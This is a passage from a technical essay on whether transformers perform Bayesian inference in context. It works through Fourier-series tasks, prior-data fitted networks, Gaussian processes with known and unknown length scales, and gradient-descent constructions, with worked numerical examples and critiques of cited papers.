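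where $\Delta L$ is the advantage of memorising in average loss and $K$ is the complexity of each predictor. At first the complexity term dominates. The loss term grows with training and eventually overtakes it if memorising has a large enough advantage. With three fitted constants, the formula explains on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on linear regression. The fitted $\beta$ falls exponentially as the feed-forward layers get wider, so larger networks seem to penalise complexity less.

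I would not put much weight on the absolute size of this penalty, because Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, then fit $\beta$ to the transformers. The preference also applies to whole predictors, whereas the Fourier experiment concerns functions within one prompt. A predictor that handles ten frequency bands correctly may be complex even when the function it returns is smooth.

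### Training as compression

A third explanation for this preference is based on the training loss. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that summing the log loss over a prompt gives the length of a code for the data. Each item is encoded using a prediction from the items before it, so good early predictions make the code shorter. Simple rules take few examples to learn, so a model trained to shorten the code should favour them.

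For a known task prior, this leads back to the marginal likelihood. If $D_i$ stands for the first $i$ examples, the chain rule of probability gives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}-\log_2 p(y_{i+1}\mid x_{i+1},D_i)=-\log_2 p(y_1,\dots,y_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

when the predictions come from the exact posterior. In the two-weight example, odds of 14 to 1 mean that the simple class encodes the outputs in 3.8 fewer bits. Since the exact Bayes predictor minimises the average log loss, the two accounts agree on the best possible model. The same holds for squared error, which corresponds to a code that assumes the same Gaussian spread for every prediction.

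Elmoznino and colleagues show that the simplicity of a model's predictions depends on the training loss, not only on the architecture. They trained the same architecture on the same tasks to predict outputs already in the prompt instead of new ones, using a bottleneck to keep the network from simply looking the answers up. This model generalised worse on short prompts, and on noisy linear and cubic problems with 15 examples it fitted polynomials of needlessly high degree.

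They also argue that compression explains cases where a model departs from the Bayesian predictor. They suggest that the network may lack the capacity to encode a complicated prior and so learns a simpler, broader one. This is plausible, but it depends on the network's limits and does not follow from the equation above.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The two Fourier mixtures nearly provide the right test. What they lack is a guarantee that the tasks are equally hard for the exact predictor. One can obtain it by dropping the constant term and drawing the inputs from 22 evenly spaced points. Numbering the points $j=0,\dots,21$,

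$$(-1)^j\cos\frac{2\pi nj}{22}=\cos\frac{2\pi(11-n)j}{22}$$

and the same holds for sines up to a sign. Flipping the sign of every second output therefore turns frequency 1 into frequency 10, frequency 2 into frequency 9, and so on. A mixture of the bands 1 to $M$ becomes a mixture of the bands $11-M$ to 10. With equal scaling, the exact predictor has the same learning curve on both, and its preferences are mirror images.

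One would train a transformer on each mixture without a curriculum, add a little output noise so that the exact posterior does not depend on tiny differences, and compare every coefficient with the exact posterior mean. Repeating this with longer training, wider networks and different activation functions would distinguish the possible sources:

| Source of the preference | Comparison of the two mixtures | Effect of more training and width | Effect of a new activation function |
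|---|---|---|---|
| Task prior alone | Equal errors and mirrored preferences | None | None |
| Architecture | Excess low-frequency strength in both | Remains | Changes |
| Limited training or size | Excess low-frequency strength in both | Shrinks | May change how fast it shrinks |

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to vary the activation functions systematically. The researchers replace the non-linear functions in a transformer with adjustable curves, tune these for one task, then freeze them and train new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition, the tuned networks learned two to three times as fast as the standard design, but few of the gains carried over to unrelated tasks. Tuning the curves on the high-frequency mixture could show whether the standard design made that mixture hard to learn.

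The compression account has no separate row because it makes the same prediction as the task prior for a model that reaches the minimum of the loss. The predictions match because the sign flip does not change any optimal code length. If a fully trained model still did worse on the high-frequency mixture, a compression theorist would have to attribute the gap to the complexity of the network's procedure, which is the architectural explanation.

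## Gaussian processes with a known kernel

The Fourier series with ten fixed frequencies is a Gaussian process that can also be described by 21 weights, but many common kernels would need infinitely many. The exact posterior for these kernels still has a closed-form mean and variance, so researchers can compare a transformer's whole predictive distribution with the exact one, whereas the Fourier experiments compared only point predictions.

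### The exact predictive distribution

Since a Gaussian process makes the function's values at any set of inputs jointly Gaussian, the kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ determines the whole prior if the mean is zero. A standard choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel

$$\kappa(x,x')=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function varies. With $\ell=1$, values at inputs one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61, and values three units apart have a correlation of 0.01.

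Suppose the prompt holds $n$ examples whose outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $Y$ be the vector of outputs, $G$ the matrix of kernel values between the example inputs, and $k_x$ the vector of kernel values between those inputs and the query $x$. The observed outputs and the next one are jointly Gaussian, so conditioning on the observed ones gives a Gaussian with mean and variance

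$$\mu(x)=k_x^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}Y,\qquad \tau(x)=\kappa(x,x)+\sigma^2-k_x^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights that depend only on the inputs. The variance does not depend on the outputs.

For example, suppose $\ell=1$, the noise variance is 0.1, and the inputs 0 and 1 have outputs 1 and 0. The kernel value between the query 0.5 and each input is 0.882. By symmetry, each output gets the weight $0.882/(1+0.607+0.1)=0.517$.

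| Query | Weight on the output at 0 | Weight on the output at 1 | Mean | Variance, noise included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.187 |
| 2 | −0.26 | 0.69 | −0.26 | 0.71 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.10 |

At query 2, the mean falls below both outputs because the function was decreasing between the examples. At query 4, the examples carry almost no information, so the prediction returns to the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1.1.

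As with Gaussian weights, matching the posterior mean does not show that a network represents uncertainty, because ridge regression and the posterior mode give the same prediction. Matching the posterior variance is better evidence, because finding the best-fitting function does not produce a variance.

### Prior-data fitted networks

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) and first tested them on Gaussian processes. Each training step samples datasets from the prior, gives the network some of the input-output pairs, and adjusts its weights to raise the probability it assigns to held-out outputs. This log-loss training needs samples from the prior but no formula for the posterior.

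The network adds the encodings of $x$ and $y$ to form one vector per example. It uses no positional encodings, so the order of the examples does not matter. Examples can attend to one another, and queries can attend to examples, but examples cannot attend to queries.

To output a distribution, the network divides the range of possible outputs into bins and uses a softmax to give each bin a probability. Müller and colleagues choose the boundaries so that every bin is equally likely under the prior, and they can attach half-normal tails at both ends. In the worked example, 100 such bins would each be about 0.03 wide near the predicted mean, which is narrow enough for the predictive standard deviation of 0.43. They would be too wide for a prompt with many nearby examples and very little noise, where the exact distribution can be narrower than a single bin.

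The exact predictive distribution here is Gaussian, so a network that outputs only a mean and a variance could represent it. Yet Müller and colleagues found that the binned output performed markedly better than a normal distribution on this task. Since the bins do not help the network represent the answer, they must make it easier to train.

The main test uses an RBF kernel with length scale 0.6, noise variance 0.0001 and inputs drawn uniformly from the unit cube in five dimensions. At each prompt length, up to 2,000 examples, Müller and colleagues compare the network's average log loss with that of the exact Gaussian process on 1,000 new datasets. The expected gap is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact distribution, so it reflects errors anywhere in the predicted distribution. The network's loss is very close to that of the exact process, and the gap shrinks as the network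 trains on more datasets. Every training dataset is new, so longer training doesn't risk overfitting, and Müller and colleagues note that further training could have improved their models.

They also plot means and 95% intervals for one-dimensional prompts. These means and intervals almost match the exact ones, including at a shorter length scale of 0.1. The plots show only a few prompts, and measuring coverage (the share of true outputs that fall inside the intervals) requires many. Later work measured coverage for a more restricted transformer.

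The agreement also depends on the kernel used in training. *Anisotropic Trust Region Warping for Prior-Data Fitted Networks in Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) compares a PFN with a Gaussian process refitted to each dataset and reports that the two begin to diverge at a length scale near 0.14, the most likely value under the PFN's prior.

### Gradient descent in function space

The exact formula requires solving a system of $n$ equations. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023) show in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* how attention layers can solve the system step by step without storing a weight vector.

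They start from the function $f_0=0$ and reduce the squared error on the examples. In the space of functions associated with the kernel, a gradient step adds one kernel-shaped bump at each example, scaled by that example's current residual:

$$f_{l+1}(x)=f_l(x)+r\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f_l(x_i)\big)\,\kappa(x,x_i)$$

An attention layer computes a sum of this form if the attention score between two inputs equals their kernel value and each example's value vector holds its residual. The layer updates the examples' residuals and the query's prediction at the same time. With the linear kernel $x^\top x'$, this reduces to ordinary gradient descent on a weight vector.

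After $l$ steps, the residual vector is $(I-rG)^lY$. If $r is small enough, the steps sum to a geometric series for $G^{-1}$, so the prediction approaches $k_x^\top G^{-1}Y$. This is the exact Bayes predictor for noise-free outputs. With noisy outputs, the same descent run to convergence would also fit the noise. In the worked example, it would predict 0.549 at the midpoint instead of 0.517.

Standard softmax attention comes close to this scheme. Its weights are exponentials of inner products, divided by their sum. For inputs of equal norm, the exponential of the inner product is an RBF kernel up to scale, so dividing by the sum is the only difference. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes one softmax layer on such inputs as a step of RBF-kernel gradient descent whose step size depends on where the query lies relative to the examples.

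Cheng and colleagues trained small transformers with different attention functions on data from Gaussian processes, with inputs on the unit sphere. Among the functions other than softmax, the one that matched the data's kernel had the lowest error. On data from the exponential kernel, softmax did better than the matching function in three-layer networks given at least six examples. With six examples, though, the matching function did better once the network had five or more layers. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees the matching function an advantage only in the limit of many layers.

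Cheng and colleagues also examined the trained weights of three-layer models with 30 examples per prompt. The construction requires the product of the query and key matrices to be a multiple of the identity, after correction for the input covariance. In most cases the trained matrices converged towards this form, but a few levelled off at a distance of about 0.2, where 0 is an exact multiple of the identity and 1 is the largest possible distance. When the layers could also change the inputs, they learned to rescale them between steps. The paper leaves the purpose of this rescaling to future work.

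The models were trained, but their design greatly limited the algorithms they could learn. They have no feed-forward blocks, their attention scores depend only on the inputs, and their value matrices have a fixed pattern of zeros. According to the theory, the construction is a stationary point of the loss, meaning the gradient there is zero, but it may not be the minimum.

### From the mean to the whole distribution

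Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, extend the construction to noisy outputs, the variance and the binned distribution. With step size $\eta$, their iteration is

$$u^{(l+1)}(x)=(1-\eta\sigma^2)\,u^{(l)}(x)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(x_i,x)\big(v_i-u^{(l)}(x_i)\big)$$

The factor $1-\eta\sigma^2$ shrinks the function at every step, which keeps it from fitting the noise. If the targets $v_i$ are the outputs, $u(x)$ converges to the predictive mean. If they are the kernel values $\kappa(x_i,x)$ between the examples and the query, $u(x)$ converges to the last term of the variance formula, which is the amount by which the examples reduce the variance. An initial attention layer copies those kernel values into the examples' vectors, and every later layer runs both iterations in parallel.

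For the worked example at query 0.5, with $\eta=0.5$, the first step gives a mean of $0.5\times0.882\times1=0.441$:

| Steps | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.100 |
| 1 | 0.441 | 0.321 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.190 |
| Exact | 0.517 | 0.187 |

At this query, each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.147, so four steps bring the mean within 0.001 of the exact answer. Other queries take longer. At query 2, the prediction depends on the difference between the two outputs as well as their sum, and each step multiplies the error in the difference by 0.753. After three steps the mean is −0.06, compared with an exact value of −0.26, and it takes 22 steps to come within 0.001 of that value.

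Kang and colleagues prove that the error falls at least exponentially with depth. For a constant step size below $1/(\lambda_1+\sigma^2)$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_n$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $G$,

$$|u^{(L)}(x)-\mu(x)|\le e^{-(1-\rho)L}\,\frac{\|k_x\|\,\|Y\|}{\lambda_n+\sigma^2},\qquad \rho=1-\eta(\lambda_n+\sigma^2)$$

This is a worst-case bound. After three steps of the worked example, it allows an error of up to 1.21 at the midpoint, where the actual error is 0.0016.

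A small feed-forward network then converts the mean and variance into bin probabilities. The score of a bin with midpoint $\xi$ is

$$\frac{\mu}{\tau}\,\xi-\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\xi^2$$

which is the logarithm of the Gaussian density apart from a constant that the softmax removes. In the worked example, a bin at 0.5 gets about 13 times the probability of an equally wide bin at 1.5. For $C$ equal bins, the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the exact and approximate distributions give to any event, is at most of order

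$$e^{-(1-\rho)L}+\delta+\frac1C+\varepsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the error of the feed-forward conversion and $\varepsilon$ is the probability of an output beyond the outermost bins.

Müller and colleagues' network cannot implement the variance part of this construction, because each example's vector would have to hold a kernel value that involves the query, and their attention mask blocks all information from queries to examples. Their network still predicts accurate intervals, so it must compute the variance in some other way. The mask does allow the mean iteration, because the residuals at the examples do not depend on the query.

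### Depth, bins and normalisation in trained models

Kang and colleagues trained transformers with the same structure as the construction. On an RBF task with two input dimensions and 64 to 128 examples, they varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the number of bins from 16 to 256. The average total variation distance from the exact distribution fell as either increased. On logarithmic axes, the decline was a straight line for bins and roughly straight for depth.

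A straight line on these axes is a power law, which is slower than the exponential rate in the theorem. The two are compatible because an average over many prompts, each with its own exponential rate, can look like a power law over a limited range of depths. The experiment supports the claim that depth helps but does not confirm the exponential rate.

The plain iteration can diverge on longer prompts. Suppose the prompt in the worked example repeats each of its two examples five times. Each step now adds up the contributions of ten examples and multiplies the error at the midpoint by −3.07 instead of 0.147, so the predictions diverge. To prevent this, the step size would have to be below 0.25. For normally distributed inputs, Kang and colleagues prove that the largest usable step shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so a step size tuned to one range of prompt lengths can fail on longer prompts.

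Dividing the attention scores by their sum, as softmax does, removes this dependence on $n$. Kang and colleagues trained 32-layer models on 64 to 128 examples with eight input dimensions and tested them on 40 to 200 examples. Outside the training range, the error rose sharply without normalisation but stayed stable with it.

The table gives the share of outputs that fell inside the 90% interval for normalised models with 16 input dimensions and a length scale of 0.8. Training used at most 256 examples per prompt. Müller and colleagues' plots do not include this coverage count.

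| Layers | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.0% | 84.8% |
| 16 | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| 32 | 90.5% | 89.7% |

The deepest model's 90% intervals keep almost exactly the right coverage on prompts four times as long as those in training. Coverage alone is weak evidence, because a model that ignored the examples and always output the prior distribution would also have 90% coverage. Kang and colleagues therefore also measure the errors in the mean and second moment. These errors fall with depth and with a wider range of training lengths, but for a given model they grow with prompt length. The paper also reports a score for the whole predictive distribution, with values as low as 0.135 for a length scale of 1.6. Noise with the stated variance of 0.2 would keep even a perfect predictor's score above 0.25, so the noise or the scale of the outputs must have differed from the description.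 This makes the coverage figures safer to use.

Stopping the plain iteration too early does not seem to explain the eight-layer model's low coverage on long prompts. In the worked example, stopping after one step gives a stated variance of 0.321, while the true expected squared error of that prediction is 0.207. Early stopping would therefore make the intervals too wide, but the trained model's intervals are too narrow. Either normalisation changes this result or the trained model has learned step sizes that do not suit long prompts.

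Kang and colleagues' guarantee overestimates the depth these models need. With a single step size, it requires a number of layers proportional to $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. A rough calculation for 1,024 examples in this experiment gives more than 450 layers for an error of 1%, yet 32 layers were enough for good coverage. The trained models can use a different step size in each layer, which speeds up convergence. The guarantee also covers the directions that converge most slowly, which often have little effect on the prediction.

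Kang and colleagues built much of the solution into the network before training. They hand-coded the conversion from mean and variance to bin scores, restricted the query and key matrices to be diagonal, and kept the construction's pattern of zeros. The experiments show that training can tune such a solver well, but they cannot show that a standard PFN would discover one. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

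### Queries far from the data

Transformer predictions depart most clearly from the exact answer on real data. Kang and colleagues fitted an RBF Gaussian process to Sacramento-area house prices, with longitude and latitude as inputs, and trained a 32-layer normalised model on data simulated from the fitted process. Across the map, the model's mean and its 5% and 95% quantiles closely match those of the Gaussian process, except in regions with no nearby observations.

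Normalisation may be the cause. In the normalised iteration, the shrinkage factor at the query becomes

$$1-\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{s_x},\qquad s_x=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(x_i,x)$$

At an example's own input, $s_x$ is at least 1 for a kernel with variance 1. At a query far from every example, $s_x$ can be close to zero, which makes the factor large and negative. At query 4 in the worked example, $s_x$ is 0.011, and with $\eta=0.5$ the factor is −3.4. The exact mean, −0.01, is still the fixed point, but the iteration moves away from it. The predicted mean goes 0.01, −0.13, 0.33, −1.22 and keeps growing in magnitude.

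A trained model can learn smaller steps that avoid such an extreme failure, but isolated queries may be too rare in training for it to handle them well. Plotting the model's error against $s_x$ would test this explanation. If it is correct, the error should rise steeply where $s_x$ is small, however many examples there are elsewhere on the map.

### Attention computed from inputs only

In the constructions above, attention scores depend only on the inputs, as the weights in the Gaussian-process formula do. A standard PFN adds the encodings of $x$ and $y$ before computing its scores, so it has to learn scores that don't depend on $y$. Sharma, Singh and Pareek (2025), in *Decoupled-Value Attention for Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, build this independence into the architecture by computing queries and keys from the inputs alone and using the outputs only in the values.

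The table shows mean squared errors for their transformers, in units of $10^{-4}$.

| Input dimensions | Exact Gaussian process | Standard attention | Input-only attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.78 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.47 | 35.6 | 4.98 |

Input-only attention makes little difference in one or two dimensions, but it reduces the error by a factor of about nine in five dimensions and about seven in ten. If the Gaussian process is the exact Bayes predictor, a model's excess error over it equals the squared distance between the model's predictions and the posterior mean. In ten dimensions, input-only attention reduces that squared distance by a factor of about 21. These figures are estimates from finite samples. In two dimensions, a convolutional network in the same comparison has a slightly lower error than the Gaussian process, although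 no model can beat the exact predictor on average.

The log loss also improves, by 2.01 in five dimensions and 0.56 in ten, so the typical probability density at the true output is about 7.5 and 1.7 times as high, respectively. Sharma and colleagues describe these gains as reductions of more than 50%, but a percentage has little meaning for this loss because changing the units of the output shifts its zero point. They also found that convolutional networks and transformers performed similarly when they used the same attention rule.

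For functions with a very short length scale of 0.03, input-only attention reduced the squared error from 0.043 to 0.004. On a power-grid problem with 64 inputs, standard attention failed to train, while the input-only transformer predicted voltages with a mean absolute error of 0.001 to 0.005. Exact Gaussian processes were more accurate, with errors of 0.0003 to 0.0005, but took more than 60 times as long.

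Standard attention probably fails in ten dimensions because it is hard to train. A wide network should be able to represent the input-only rule, since it can encode $x$ and $y$ in separate directions and ignore $y$ when it computes its attention scores. With five inputs, Müller and colleagues' standard network also came very close to the exact Gaussian process, while the standard model in this comparison has about 70 times the exact error. The two papers use different kernels and amounts of training, so it is unclear how much of the gap longer training would close.

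Input-only attention still differs from the Gaussian-process formula. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a single layer that averages the raw outputs 1 and 0 cannot predict the −0.26 that the exact formula gives at query 2. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on the encoding of the outputs and later layers to correct it.

They also prove that, with linear encodings of the inputs, the attention weights form an RBF kernel. This holds exactly only if the encoded example inputs all have the same length, because longer ones otherwise get extra weight in the softmax. With the raw inputs 0 and 1 and the query 0.5, dot-product scores give weights of 0.38 and 0.62, although the two examples are equally far from the query. A nonlinear encoding can fix this by mapping every input to a vector of the same length.

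For a known kernel, excluding the outputs from the scores does not make predictions less accurate, because the exact weights do not depend on the outputs. The weights do depend on them if the model also has to infer the length scale from the outputs.

### Looking for the iteration in a standard PFN

None of these papers looks for gradient descent inside a standard PFN. Cheng and colleagues inspect weights, but only in networks built to suit the construction, and Müller and colleagues compare outputs. Since gradient descent converges at different speeds at queries 0.5 and 2 in the worked example, one could test for it by training a linear readout at each layer to recover the current prediction, then tracking that prediction at both queries. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would come within 0.001 of the exact mean after 4 steps at query 0.5 and 22 steps at query 2. A network that solves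 the equations directly should reach both answers at about the same layer.

A network with a different step size in each layer could narrow that difference, so the test should use many prompts. For each prompt, the eigenvectors of $G$ split the outputs into components that gradient descent fits at different speeds. If components with large eigenvalues consistently settle in earlier layers, the network is using an iterative method of this kind. If all the components settle together, the constructions do not describe how the network reaches the exact answer.

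## Gaussian processes with unknown smoothness

The exact predictions in the previous section assume that the kernel is known. In practice, the length scale usually has to be inferred from the examples. If every training prompt has its own random length scale, the exact Bayes predictor averages over length scales, and its predictions are no longer linear in the outputs. A transformer trained on such prompts could learn to compute this average or to pick a single length scale.

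### The average and its substitutes

For a known length scale $\ell$, let $\mu_\ell(x)$ and $\tau_\ell(x)$ be the exact predictive mean and variance, and let $G_\ell$ be the matrix of kernel values between the example inputs. If $\ell$ has prior $p(\ell)$, the exact posterior predictive distribution is

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int \mathcal N\big(y;\,\mu_\ell(x),\,\tau_\ell(x)\big)\,p(\ell\mid D)\,d\ell,\qquad p(\ell\mid D)\propto p(\ell)\,\mathcal N(Y;\,0,\,G_\ell+\sigma^2I)$$

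The last factor is the marginal likelihood, which is lower for length scales that could equally well have produced many other outputs. Each $\mu_\ell(x)$ is linear in the outputs $Y$, but the weights $p(\ell\mid D)$ also depend on $Y$, so the average is not linear. The integral generally has no closed form because $\ell$ appears inside a matrix inverse and a determinant. With a finite list of length scales, the integral becomes a sum that a computer can evaluate exactly.

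The most common substitute is the best fit, also called empirical Bayes. It finds the length scale $\ell$ that maximises the marginal likelihood, sometimes multiplied by the prior, and predicts as if that value were certain. The other substitute draws length scales from $p(\ell\mid D)$ by Monte Carlo sampling and averages their predictions. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) uses sampling to carry uncertainty about the kernel through to its final estimates. Sampling approaches the exact answer as the number of samples grows, but running the optimiser longer doesn't make the best fit account for uncertainty about $\ell$.

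### Two length scales and two examples

Suppose the noise variance is 0.1 and the kernel is RBF with variance 1 and a length scale equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The prompt has two examples, at inputs 0 and 1, and the query is at 2.

| Outputs | Probability of length scale 2 | Mean if 0.5 | Mean if 2 | Average | Best fit | Best linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
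| 2, 2 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| 1, 0 | 0.42 | −0.02 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

Doubling the outputs from 1 to 2 multiplies the average by 2.4, because two large, equal outputs are stronger evidence for the longer length scale. The best fit exactly doubles, because the same length scale fits best both times. The last column shows the most accurate predictor that is linear in the outputs, a Gaussian process whose kernel is the average of the two kernels. Its prediction in the third row has the wrong sign.

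The best fit is also overconfident. In the first row, its variance at the query is 0.37, compared with 0.67 for the exact distribution, and its 90% interval contains the true output with only 80% probability. Squared error differs little, at 0.71 for the best fit and 0.67 for the average. Log loss is more sensitive, and is at least 0.17 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher for the best fit than for the average, so the best fit typically gives the true output a density about 16% lower.

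### A trained network against both substitutes

Besides their fixed-kernel networks, Müller and colleagues trained a PFN on Gaussian processes with a random length scale, output scale and noise level. They used a Matérn kernel, which gives rougher functions than the RBF kernel, and a gamma prior with mean 0.5 for the length scale. On 1,000 new datasets at each prompt length, they compared the network's log loss with that of a best fit and that of NUTS, the sampler from the low-rank experiments.

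The network had the lowest loss. Excluding training time, it was also more than 200 times as fast as the best fit and 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast as NUTS. Expected log loss equals the divergence from the exact distribution plus a constant, so the network was closer than the best fit or NUTS to the exact average, which nobody had computed.

The transformer's win over NUTS is weak evidence of accuracy, because a long enough NUTS run would have approached the exact answer. In one setting, NUTS took only eight warm-up steps and eight samples. The win over the best fit is more informative, but it may not come from averaging over length scales, since the output scale was random too. With few examples, a best fit can badly underestimate the output scale and give intervals that are far too narrow.

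A later comparison was much closer. In *PFNs4BO*, Müller, Feurer and colleagues (2023) trained a network on another prior with random length scales, output scale and noise, modelled on an existing system for Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation searches for a function's maximum in few evaluations, using a model's predictions to choose each input. On functions drawn from the prior, the network and the best fit had similar likelihoods. The table shows which of the two found the higher value after 50 evaluations, on 1,000 functions for each number of inputs.

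| Inputs | Network better | Best fit better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 206 | 555 |
| 2 | 154 | 144 | 702 |
| 10 | 171 | 169 | 660 |

Even the largest difference, with one input, could easily be due to chance. Ties in optimisation are also weak evidence that two models make the same predictions, because different predictions can still lead the search to the same maximum.

In one of the two experiments, a standard PFN was clearly closer to the exact average than the best fit was, and in the other it was at least about as close. On this evidence, it behaves more like the average than like a single best fit, but the experiments do not show that it matches the average. If only the length scale were random, a direct test would take little compute. It would compute the exact average on a fine grid of length scales and compare it with the network's predictions on prompts of two to ten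 examples, where the length scale is still uncertain. Doubling the outputs would help to distinguish averaging from using a single best fit, as it does in the table of two length scales.

### Nine kernels and a network that cannot choose

Kang and colleagues used a Gaussian-process prior with a length scale of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with all nine combinations equally likely. The exact predictive distribution is therefore a mixture of nine Gaussians, which can be computed. They trained normalised transformers on prompts of up to 256 examples with 16 input dimensions, but did not report the score of the exact mixture or of the best fit.

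The networks' scores improve slightly with depth, and their 90% and 95% intervals have roughly the right coverage. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that their account of depth and normalisation also applies to random kernels. But the 50% intervals contain 56% to 60% of the outputs, which suggests a different explanation.

These models use the same restricted architecture as in the fixed-kernel experiments, so the predicted mean is linear in the outputs, the predicted variance does not depend on them, and the prediction is always a single binned Gaussian. They therefore cannot infer the length scale from the outputs, so they can compute neither the average nor the best fit. At most, they can learn something like the last column of the two-length-scale table.

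The coverage figures fit this interpretation. Kang and colleagues' scores for fixed kernels imply typical errors of about 0.96 at length scale 0.4 and 0.54 at 0.8, and interpolation gives about 0.40 at 1.2. The table compares the coverage of the trained models at 256 examples with the coverage of a hypothetical network that centres its predictions correctly but uses one Gaussian width for all three length scales.

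| Interval | Trained models | One width for all length scales |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57–59% | 57% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 94% | 94% |

The intervals are too wide for smooth functions and too narrow for rough ones, and these errors cancel at the 90% level. Reporting coverage separately for each length scale would show this directly. With 256 examples, the exact predictor should usually identify the length scale that produced the prompt and adjust the interval width accordingly.

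Kang and colleagues suggest, but leave to future work, an extension in which each attention head runs the iteration for one kernel and another module supplies the mixture weights. The weights are the harder part because they require the determinant of $G_\ell+\sigma^2I$, which the iteration does not produce.

### Rates for unknown smoothness

Statistical theory offers a different kind of guarantee. It asks how fast the error falls as the number of examples $n$ grows. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study a prior that mixes a finite number of smoothness levels, where the level roughly counts how many derivatives a function has. For a true function of smoothness $\beta$ with $d$ inputs, they prove that the posterior mean has expected squared error of at most

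$$C\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $n$. With one input, ten times as many examples divide this bound by 4.6 if $\beta=1$ and by 7.7 if $\beta=4$. The predictor does not need to know $\beta$ in advance. Ma and colleagues also prove that no estimator can achieve a faster rate, even one that is given the distribution of the test functions.

The extension to transformers splits the network's error into two parts: its distance from the posterior mean, and the posterior mean's distance from the true function. The first part becomes negligible if the network is large enough, it trains on enough prompts, and training finds the weights with the lowest training loss. The theorem doesn't specify the network size or number of prompts required, and both may grow with $n$. The guarantee also holds under some shift between training and test functions of the same smoothness, although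 a larger shift may require a larger network.

The experiment uses a 24-layer transformer and functions of five inputs that vary along only one direction. The error falls as smoothness increases, roughly in the pattern the formula predicts. But every prompt has 30 examples, so the experiment does not measure how fast the error falls as $n$ grows.

Even a rate would not show that a network matches the posterior mean. A network whose error was always three times that of the posterior mean would have the same rate, because the factor of three is absorbed into $C$. The theorem shows that the network gets close to the posterior mean only as its size and training data grow, and it does not give the distance for a particular trained model.

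*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (January 2026) proves that a transformer can reach the best rate by imitating local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the examples near the query and uses no task prior. Reaching this rate therefore reveals little about which method a transformer uses. In the construction, a few layers weight the examples by distance from the query, further layers build the polynomial terms, and the rest run gradient descent on the weighted least-squares problem. The number of parameters grows only as $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, whereas in earlier constructions it grew as a power of $n$.

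This construction requires the smoothness $\alpha$ to be known, because the neighbourhood has width $n^{-1/(2\alpha+d)}$. With 1,000 examples and one input, the width is 0.10 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.25 for $\alpha=2$. The guarantee for a trained network also assumes bounded noise, inputs that cover the whole domain, and training that comes close enough to the lowest possible loss. In the paper's Fourier-series experiment, the transformer's error stays below the local cubic estimator's, but both errors fall similarly as prompts grow.

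Smoothness in these theorems also differs from the length scale. Every function drawn from an RBF Gaussian process has infinitely many derivatives, whether the length scale is 0.1 or 10. For a Matérn kernel, changing the length scale stretches the function without changing the number of derivatives, so it affects the constant but not the exponent. The theorems are therefore little help in judging whether a network has inferred the length scale.

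### A length-scale prior fixed during training

Because a PFN learns its prior during training, users cannot easily change that prior afterwards. In *Anisotropic Trust Region Warping for Prior-Data Fitted Networks in Bayesian Optimisation* (October 2026), Younger, Chugh and De Ath measured how well the network from *PFNs4BO* performs at different length scales. They drew noise-free functions from a Matérn kernel with length scales between 0.021 and 2, gave the network 20 examples per input dimension, and compared its log-likelihood with that of a best-fit Gaussian process.

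With one input dimension, the two models perform equally well up to a length scale of about 0.1. The network then falls steadily behind, trailing by about 2.5 nats at a length scale of 2. With ten input dimensions, the gap appears at a length scale of about 0.5 and reaches only 0.4 nats. The network's training prior for the length scale is a gamma distribution with a peak at 0.1385 and a mean of 0.80. Since the gap in one dimension appears near the peak, Younger and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on distance from the peak, even for length scales well within the prior.

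An exact average would not behave like this. Only 12% of the length-scale prior lies below the peak, and 29% lies above 1. The exact average therefore gives any set of outputs at least 0.29 times the density given by a predictor whose prior is restricted to length scales above 1, so its total log loss over a whole prompt is at most 1.25 nats higher. The length-scale prior alone can hardly explain a loss of 2.5 nats on a single prediction after 20 examples.

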